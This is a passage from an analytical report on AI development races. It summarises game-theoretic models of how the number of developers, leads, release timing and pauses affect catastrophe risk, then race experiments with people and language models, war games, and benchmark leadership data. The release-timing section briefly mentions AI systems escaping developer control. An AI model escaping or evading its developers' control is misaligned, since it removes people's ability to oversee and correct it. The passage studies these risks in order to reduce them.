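- k measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.

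Gan's result takes three steps.

The first step is to calculate what a developer gains by delaying a month. Each developer accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so if one of them takes a month longer, total hazard falls by V/N. A small cut in hazard raises the developer's expected payoff by the same proportion.

The second step is to calculate what a developer loses by delaying for a month. It loses r because its income comes later, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. When all the developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by k × (1/N) × (N − 1)/N. Multiplying this reduction by P gives the expected loss. As a proportion of the developer's whole stake, P/N + B, that loss is k(N − 1)P/[N(P + NB)].

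**Step 3: comparing the two.** The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as r plus the loss of prize money. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ N r + k (N − 1) P/(P + N B).

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. Its first term rises with N because each developer takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard. The second rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

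Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, k at 0.075 and P at three times B. With this k, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. For three developers, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so each will accept a month's delay only if V is at least 8.3 per cent, or 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, no developer's odds change and the industry as a whole takes all the hazard into account, so V only has to reach r, or 0.25 per cent.

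| Developers | Hurdle (per month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a fifth developer makes no difference, because four already put everything they can into research after setting aside 5 per cent for safety. Going from three developers to two lowers the probability about as much as requiring all three to use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety. That requirement would lower the probability only to 54 per cent, because the developers would also put more into capability research.

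The 75 per cent probability at full speed is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose k so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The figures for two and four developers depend on those choices. If the probability is 25 per cent instead, the hurdle for three developers falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it is below about 12 per cent, no value of k makes three developers spend half their computing power on research.

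That is awkward, because Gan reports that surveyed AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that the probability during a fast takeoff should be higher than a general forecast, which also covers the possibility that no such takeoff happens. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size, a fall from 75 to 53 per cent.

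### When only one developer slows down

In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three cut to the common level. One developer's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would.

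Milder restraint has a similar result. If one developer cuts its research to 10 per cent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 per cent and the probability is 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three cut theirs to 10 per cent.

When one developer slows down, its rivals have a reason to slow down too, because each becomes more likely to win the prize and has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they also have a reason to speed up, because as long as a rival's chance of winning is below one half, another month's head start raises that chance by more than before. Gan shows that after a small slowdown by one developer, rivals slow down if P/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers the boundary is 3, which is the value Gan assumes for P/B, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With four developers the boundary is 8, so rivals would speed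 up at the assumed value.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding, according to UChicago Harris, that when one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan's result for large cuts points in the same direction, but the models differ on whether rivals match most of the slowdown or only a little of it. That depends on how valuable the prize is and how much a head start helps in winning it, and neither model can determine these for the AI market.

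### Does each developer add its own danger?

In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so a fall from three developers to two represents a company that disappears along with its chips. The closest case would be a developer that stopped voluntarily and kept its chips idle.

In the main version of the model, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, so removing a developer does not directly reduce the hazard. When three become two, each survivor accounts for half the hazard instead of a third. The fall from 75 per cent to 53 per cent happens entirely because the survivors choose to slow down.

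This makes sense if the danger comes from the technology itself. The leading developers use similar methods, and if those methods have a hidden flaw, it will probably appear in all their systems. Removing one company would then leave the flaw in the others' systems. Armstrong and colleagues' model is similar because only the winner can cause a disaster and there is always one winner.

But if catastrophes come from separate mistakes, such as a failed test or a stolen model, each developer adds its own danger. Gan also models this case, with a fixed hazard per developer. Removing one of three developers then immediately eliminates a third of the hazard, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 60 per cent even if the survivors continue at the same speed. They do slow down, but less than in the main version, because each still considers only its original third of the hazard.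 The hurdle falls from 8.3 per cent to 7.5 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent in the main version. Interpolating between Gan's published figures gives a final probability of about 56 per cent.

The two assumptions lead to nearly the same total, 53 and 56 per cent, for different reasons. They differ more in what they imply about how the remaining developers behave. If there are four developers and each adds its own hazard, removing one raises the hurdle from 8.0 to 8.3 per cent, so the other three race a little harder. Gan finds that total risk still falls in the cases examined, because there is one fewer source of danger.

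The 56 per cent is also very close to the 57 per cent that results when one developer slows almost to a stop. A company that does so much less research than its rivals has almost no chance of winning the prize and adds very little hazard, so its closure would change little. The model leaves out the company's influence on laws and on other companies' safety practices.

### Where the resources go

When rivals take over the displaced developer's chips and staff, the same resources end up with fewer firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result for a fixed pool of resources fits this case well. In their model, having fewer firms means AGI arrives later and doom is less likely.

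Destroying the resources would certainly delay AGI, but whether it would also make AGI safer depends on how many firms remain. Below the critical number, the remaining firms would have spent part of the inherited resources on safety, so destroying those resources makes AGI more dangerous when it comes. Above it, the firms would have used the resources in a way that raises the risk, so it is safer if nobody gets them. Someone deciding whether rivals should be allowed to buy a failed developer's data centres would therefore want to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number. The model shows why that number exists, but estimating it for the real industry would require knowing what firms expect to gain from AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

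Gan's equations also imply that the two survivors would race no faster if each received half of the third company's chips than if those chips disappeared. Each would reach its preferred pace with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest to serve customers. The reason is that Gan leaves income from customers out of the developers' payoffs. Real developers limit their research partly because customers will pay for the same chips, so extra chips would probably let them do more research.

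If a new company replaces the old one, the number of developers returns to what it was and the benefit of having fewer competitors disappears. The benefit might last a year or two while the newcomer catches up. A mass departure or a break-up could leave more developers than before. In Gan's model, going from three developers to four raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent. The effect would be smaller in practice if some of the resulting companies were too weak to stay at the frontier.

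A cautious newcomer could have the opposite effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed could reduce risk and encourage private firms to be more careful. In that case, replacing a displaced developer would be better than leaving its place empty.

The number of developers would hardly matter if they all published their capability findings immediately. Gan shows that no developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would move them all forward together, so all of them would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers publish late and withhold some findings, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

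### Why identical developers are a problem

Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down, because some of it also improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product, and that fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. Customers don't want a coding tool that deletes their files, for example. But the article argues that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic risks. Removing a competitor could therefore make ordinary products less reliable while reducing the pressure to take catastrophic risks.

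A more serious problem for studying displacement is that all the developers in each of these models care equally about safety. Armstrong and colleagues' teams differ in skill but have the same enmity and aversion to disaster. Gan's developers all spend 5 per cent on safety and want the same things. The models can therefore estimate the effect of losing a developer, but not whether that effect depends on how careful the developer was.

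The three-developer example with unequal care has the opposite weakness, because the surviving developers don't react to the change unless we assume they do. In that example, the survivors' risk had to fall by about 19 per cent to make up for the loss of the most careful developer. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 per cent in Armstrong and colleagues' model when everyone's capability is known, and by 29 per cent in Gan's. If those figures were right, the benefit of reduced competition would narrowly outweigh the loss of the careful developer. But all of them rest on invented or assumed inputs, so they show only that the two effects could be of similar size. If the developers differed somewhat more in care, the loss would outweigh the benefit.

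Gan's calculations suggest that how fully developers account for the risk they create could matter more than how many developers there are. In one variation, three developers compete for the same prize, but each counts all of the hazard its research adds, instead of only a third. They spend 3.1 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 33 per cent. The probability is 53 per cent with two developers who each count only their own share of the hazard.

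## Models of leads, release timing and pauses

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, removing a leader can make the race more dangerous if its followers are level with each other. But the teams choose their precautions only once, so the model leaves out when to release a product and whether to pause, two decisions that a lead directly affects.

### What a secure lead pays for

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early version of the argument that a lead is good for safety. A company that is sure of finishing first loses little by taking its time, so it will spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators give it reason to. In a close race, it will spend less. Close rivals also find it harder to cooperate, because each has more to gain by breaking an agreement and so less reason to trust the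 other.

However, even a guaranteed winner will spend too little on safety if customers can't judge how safe its product is and it doesn't pay for harm to outsiders. Askell and colleagues add that a company able to keep out all future competitors would have weaker market incentives to be safe, because unhappy customers couldn't switch to a competitor. It would still have some incentive, because they could buy less.

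The argument also assumes that being first is valuable. In some industries later entrants do better because they can copy the pioneer and learn from its mistakes. If this is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry and a lead matters less.

### Release now or test first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how two evenly matched rivals act when each has a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it in the first of two periods and decide in the second whether to release it. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product. If the product is unsafe, the firm pays damages and withdraws it. Firms that release at the same time share the market equally, but a firm that releases first keeps more than half after its rival enters.

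Tests can miss an unsafe product but never flag a safe one. The two firms use similar methods, so their products may share faults. The model represents this with a correlation that runs from 0 (faults are independent) to 1 (the products are either both safe or both unsafe).

Suppose each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, damages are 1, the two periods count equally, and tests catch every fault. If only one firm releases an untested product, it can expect to lose 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in the first period. If both do, they share the market and the loss, so each can expect to lose 0.05.

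The gain from going first is the extra market share in the second period. The early firm gets this only if both products are safe, because otherwise it has withdrawn its own product or has no rival. If the early firm keeps 74 per cent of the market instead of 50, its expected gain is 0.24 times the chance that both products are safe.

| Correlation | Chance that both are safe | Gain from going first | Result |
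| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0.049 | Both firms test |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.078 | Both test, or both release untested |
| 1 | 45% | 0.108 | Both release untested |

Similar technology makes premature release more likely because each firm expects its rival's product to work if its own does. At a correlation of 1, the gain of 0.108 exceeds the loss of 0.10, so each firm releases immediately whatever the other does. Each then expects to earn 0.175 over the two periods, compared with 0.225 if both had tested.

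At a correlation of 0.5, the result depends on fear of missing out. The gain of 0.078 is too small to justify releasing alone at a loss of 0.10, but large enough to justify releasing alongside a rival at a loss of 0.05. Each firm therefore tests or rushes depending on which it expects the other to do. A false rumour about a competitor's launch could start a rush that neither firm wanted. Choi and colleagues find that this fear greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

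When tests are unreliable, a firm may also want to wait and watch what happens to its rival's product. This produces three regimes as the chance of a fault rises. With damages at 1 and the early firm keeping 74 per cent of the market, the model's formulas put the first boundary at about 60 per cent and the second at about 73 per cent:

- Between 50 and 60 per cent, competition can cause premature release.
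- Between 60 and 73 per cent, it can cause too little early release, because each firm hopes to learn from the other's experience.
- Above 73 per cent, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate, so competition causes no distortion.

Whether a distortion appears in the first two ranges depends on the correlation and the quality of the tests. The ranges also assume that firms don't rush solely out of fear of missing out, which can also happen in the second range.

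"Too little" here means too little to maximize the two firms' combined profits. If a fault could do enormous harm to the public, and the later period doesn't count for much more than the first, society is better off when neither firm releases an untested product, so the middle regime is good for safety.

In the 55 per cent example, a single firm would always test, because it can expect 0.45 from testing and 0.35 from releasing immediately. Removing one of two evenly matched rivals would therefore end the rush. But a single firm considers only its own damages. If a fault would do harm of 10 to society but the firm would pay only 1, and a safe product is worth 1 to customers on top of the firm's profit, then with perfect tests it would be best for society if the firm tested whenever the chance of a fault was above about 17 per cent. The firm would test only above 50 per cent.

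The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a faulty product before it does more harm. This assumption fits an unreliable chatbot better than published weights or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### When level rivals can pause

A company that delays a release can keep developing its models, whereas a company that pauses stops making them more capable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, the highest capability that researchers know how to handle, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits.

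Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's full-speed development lowers them. Let g be the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed. If both firms slow to speed g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival continues at full speed.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent and g is one half. Slowing together then costs each firm 5 per cent a year, and slowing alone costs 10 per cent. If the yearly hazard above the threshold is constant, these two costs divide the possibilities:

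| Hazard above the threshold | What two level firms at the threshold do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% a year | Race |
| 5% to 10% a year | Either race or keep pace with safety |
| Above 10% a year | Keep pace with safety |

In the middle range, the firms can hold back without a government because each knows that breaking away would start a race both want to avoid. But if each expects the other to race anyway, neither gains by slowing down. Above 10 per cent, a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

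Firms past the threshold find it harder to pause, since their existing models remain dangerous while they wait. If the hazard is 7.5 per cent a year and the firms discount future profits by 30 per cent a year, they will wait up to about ten months for safety to catch up, so they will pause only if they are no more than about five months of full-speed progress past the threshold. With a discount rate of only 15 per cent, they would wait nearly two years.

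Either firm can cheat if its rival sees a new AI model only some time after it is built. The firm can race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed half speed, gaining half a month's lead for every month of concealment. With a hazard of 7.5 per cent, both firms would still keep pace with safety even if the delay were 2.7 years, but with a hazard of 5.5 per cent, the delay would have to be less than about five months. Outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. This version of the model counts danger only from released AI models, so it probably understates the harm from secrecy.

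*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot resume development once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not beyond a definite limit. If each learns of the other's stop slowly, both may race forever because neither expects its own stop to be noticed in time, and disaster is then certain.

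Trust matters as well as information. If each firm thinks its rival may never stop, and trust is low enough, both race until disaster. At moderate trust, faster detection can make things worse for a while, because each firm prefers to see the other stop first. A displaced leader's successor might start with less trust than the leader had, especially if it was a newcomer that its rivals knew little about.

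### Whether the leader spends its lead

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it, which in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* means slowing down while the follower catches up. In one numerical example, the leader starts at the safety threshold and the follower starts slightly behind. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races immediately and 0.340 if it slows down but the follower never does. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the follower catches up and then slows down too. So even a leader at the safety threshold does better by slowing down only if it thinks the follower is likely enough to do the same.

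A longer lead doesn't always make the leader more willing to slow down. With a hazard of 7.5 per cent and the other figures used above, a leader at the threshold will let its rival catch up if the lead is less than about 16 months of full-speed progress. If the lead is longer, the leader keeps racing, because it would have to give up too much of its advantage before the two firms could slow down together. This is a problem for anyone who wants the most careful developer to get as far ahead as possible, but it disappears when the hazard is above 10 per cent, because the leader then slows down however long its lead is.

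The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In Gan's main settings, a month of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8 per cent. If we treat the leader's models as the only source of danger and ignore growth in computing power during the pause, a six-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 57 per cent. The same pause taken halfway to the final level of capability lowers it only to about 70 per cent, because by then the existing models are much more dangerous to keep running and some of the risk has already passed.

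A leader may still prefer to save its lead for the end, when the evidence of danger should be clearer. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage. If researchers learn much more from advanced models, as Anthropic has argued, these figures understate the value of a later pause.

A lead is also useless for safety if a rival can erase it during the pause by stealing the weights or copying published methods. The rival might also have been closer than it looked, with an unreleased model as good as the leader's. A leader that suspects any of this will behave as though the race were close, even if it is six months ahead.

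A large lead also affects how followers behave. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that rivals may be especially reckless if they think the winner could turn its lead into lasting dominance, and that this fear could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. A large lead therefore makes development safer overall only if the leader's extra care outweighs any care its followers abandon to catch up.

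### A leader six months ahead

Suppose company A finishes a powerful model in January, and companies B and C will both finish equally powerful models in July. Testing a model thoroughly takes four months. A shuts down in January, and nobody else gets its model.

The table shows when the public would first get such a model, assuming that it passes any tests.

| What A would have done | If A stays | If A goes and B and C rush | If A goes and B and C test |
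| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test first | May, tested | July, untested | November, tested |
| Release immediately | January, untested | July, untested | November, tested |

Removing A makes the first release less safe only if A would have tested and B and C would rush. If A would have released immediately, removing it gives the world at least six more months to prepare. With the figures in the release example, B and C will certainly rush if their products share the same faults, and may rush if the correlation is 0.5.

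A's testing protects the public less than the table suggests if A keeps the results to itself, as firms do in Choi and colleagues' model. Suppose A finds a serious fault in April and withholds its model. B and C, unaware of it, could release models with the same fault in July.

The comparison is different if A would have used its lead to pause, which it could do only once. If A had stopped development in January, B and C would have caught up in July, so closing A delays the frontier by the same six months. But closing A also loses the safety research that A could have done on its model during those months, when B and C had nothing as advanced to study. That research would make B and C safer only if A shared it and they had time to use it.

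## Race experiments with people and language models

The formal models describe what a rational developer would do when a rival gains ground or drops out. People may behave differently, so Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to race each other online and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### The rules of the game

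Each participant ran a company racing one other. In every round, both simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

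Players also earned a few points in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned a player more in each round, whatever the rival did, but at the end the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied players both faced this risk, but a loser did not and kept its round earnings.

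Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each under the 10 per cent cap, 27 under the 60 per cent cap and 7 under the 90 per cent cap. So at the two higher caps, both players would score more if both always chose Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe once would finish half a step ahead of a rival who never did, and would take the whole prize. That player could expect about 99 points in a nine-round race, even under the 90 per cent cap.

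### The planned tests failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before they collected data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict how that player would race. Instead, from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

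The researchers added the group with the 10 per cent cap afterwards, because a revised version of their theory predicted a clearer difference there. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, and its difference from each of the other groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). However, the three groups played on different dates and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the caps no longer make a significant difference.

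### Copying a rival, and falling behind

The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. They are more likely to be flukes, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some pattern by chance. The analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round on.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise that chance to about 65 per cent. In a simpler version, the coefficient is 0.863, which would raise the chance to 70 per cent. This finding is easier to believe than most exploratory ones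 because people in many other repeated games also copy the other player's last move.

The association is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, with a coefficient of 0.282 that narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That analysis allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from some pairs settling into Unsafe play and others into Safe play, rather than from players copying each other round by round.

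People who opened with Unsafe also chose it slightly more often later. The coefficient is 0.291 in the simplest regression, but it falls to 0.217 in the fullest one and is no longer significant at the usual level.

The effect of position, which gives the paper its title, is the least secure of these results. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296, meaning that people who were ahead chose Unsafe less often (p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). In the registered analysis it is −0.286, just short of significance (p = 0.064). In a simpler version it is positive, but also not significant.

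Even the −0.296 applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients for the other cases gives a different picture:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Both Safe | −0.30 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Only the player Unsafe | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 |

Players tended to be more cautious when ahead if both players had just been careful, and apparently less cautious when ahead if they had just taken a risk themselves. The published figures don't show whether the last three rows differ reliably from zero.

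The game's rules could also produce a position effect even if players don't fear falling behind. Only winners risk a setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe and earn 1.4 extra points each round without expecting a penalty. In real AI development, being in third place doesn't protect a developer or anyone else, because a careless follower can cause a catastrophe without winning.

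Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, so the players in front include many who were inclined to choose Unsafe all along. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients describe associations and do not isolate causes.

### The same race with language models

Fernández Domingos and Han then joined a larger group that gave the game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people with seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and three of Google's smaller Gemini models. Each model played 30 two-company races against itself.

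Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

The models also reacted differently to the cap on risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time under all three caps. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100 per cent under the lowest cap to 54 per cent under the highest. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest. The researchers' theory, in which strategies that earn more points become more common, predicts a similar drop, from 98 per cent Unsafe under the 60 per cent cap to 2 per cent under the 90 per cent cap. People's choices hardly changed between those two caps.

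GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but its choices were less closely tied to the rival's last move. That move carried 48 per cent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, and only 7 per cent in the one for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51 per cent, much closer to the human one, although it chose Unsafe far less often than people did. Individual models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into 11 common patterns and found human games in all of them, but every Claude Opus 5 game they examined fell into one of two patterns.

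These percentages depend heavily on the prompt, so they aren't a good measure of the models' attitudes to safety. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The test doesn't show how well the main seven understood the game.

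### Three, four and five companies

For races with more than two companies, the group generalised the scoring for each round. The companies divide 4 points in proportion to the steps they have just taken, and each one that chose Safe then loses 1 point. With two companies, this scoring gives the original payoffs. The prize, the caps and the rule for ending a race stay the same.

Two models played these races against copies of themselves, with the following rates of Unsafe choices:

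| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. With GPT-5-nano, races among four companies were more dangerous than races among three or five.

As the number of companies grew, the prompts also got longer and the payoff from everyone choosing Safe fell. Under that choice, each company earns a third of a point per round in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a race of five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size. For these reasons, Pham and colleagues don't claim to have found an effect of group size. They ran no matching two-company races, so the results can't show what happens when three companies become two, the step that lowers risk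 most in Gan's model.

Position had no consistent effect in these larger races. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described the executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because choosing Unsafe put companies in front, the same complication as in the human races.

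### When the company in front disappears

Neither experiment removed a player partway through, so they provide only indirect evidence about displacement. When a leader drops out, the second-place company takes the lead and has different rivals to react to.

The human results don't clearly predict how taking the lead affects a player's choices. The coefficients in the fullest analysis imply that when a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe goes from one step behind to one step ahead, that chance falls to about 36 per cent if both players had just chosen Safe. It rises to about 58 per cent if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe.

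The copying result is more useful because it supports the idea that the effect of a displacement depends on which developer falls, which the models with identical developers can't show. When a leader falls, its followers lose either a careful rival to copy or a reckless one that was pushing them to take risks. But each person in the experiment had only one rival. In a race of three or more, people might copy the leader, their nearest rival or whoever was taking the most risks.

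A cheap, direct test would be to run races between three people, remove the leader after five rounds in a random half of the races, and compare what the other two people do next in each half.

Even that would be weak evidence about how a company's board would behave. The participants were 28 years old on average and received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Choosing Unsafe added 1.4 points to a round's earnings, worth less than three pence. They had two minutes to decide, alone, and knew exactly what their rival had done. Directors take longer, have lawyers and engineers to advise them, and often have to guess what a competitor is doing. Laboratory experiments with students playing for small sums would have much the same limitations.

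The results could overstate or understate how much risk a real developer would take. The threat of lawsuits could make a board more careful than an online volunteer, but a prize worth hundreds of billions of dollars could make it less careful. Because a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, the experiment also can't measure how far people would hold back to protect others.

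War games can involve people who are closer to such decisions. RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises about crises over AGI, whose players include policymakers and people from industry. Girven counts 52 sessions in a year, across nine scenarios.

In the scenario closest to the loss of a leading developer, the leader succeeds. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants recommended how the US president should respond. They first heard that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company claimed to have reached it already and asked the government for direct support.

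Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

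If the same company had been failing, officials would probably have split in a similar way. Those who feared China would want to rescue it or quickly move its staff and chips to another American developer, and they would have little patience for checking how careful that developer was. This is a guess, because all six sessions used the same scenario, which didn't include a company in trouble.

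## Who could take over: capability, customers and computing power

The leading AI developers are close in capability, and the one in front rarely stays there for long. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The research group Epoch AI builds this index by combining results from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Anthropic's five-point lead equalled just over four months of progress. OpenAI closed the gap in about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by 17 November and matches Fable 5.2 on the index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

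Leads like these can be smaller than the error in measuring them. When GPT-6 Astra was new, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, a gap of about seven weeks. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, scored them at 169 and 166, a gap of eleven weeks.

### How often the leader changes

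Based on Epoch's scores and the models' release dates, the top place on the index has changed hands 11 times since the start of 2024, not counting ties. Ten periods in the lead both began and ended in that time, and their median length was 78 days.

| Developer | Completed spells in the lead | Shortest | Longest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 5 | 67 days | 216 days | 735 days |
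| Anthropic | 3 | 40 days | 86 days | 210 days |
| Google | 2 | 16 days | 23 days | 39 days |

OpenAI led for three-quarters of the time and regained the lead within three months each time a rival overtook it. Some of these lead changes are doubtful. For example, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 by 0.3 points, when the margin of error on each score was several points. The index also leaves out models that developers use internally but haven't released.

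Different models lead on other tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by one point, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported. Fable 5.2 then passed it, scoring 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Carbon third, at 60. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 commercially valuable fields but finds it poor at software engineering.

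If either OpenAI or Anthropic closed, the other could offer a model of about the same general ability, though it might be noticeably worse for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both companies' models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models give a rough idea of what would remain if several closed developers disappeared at once. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157 on Epoch's index. The first closed model to score at least as high was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so open models reached that score a little over four months after closed ones.

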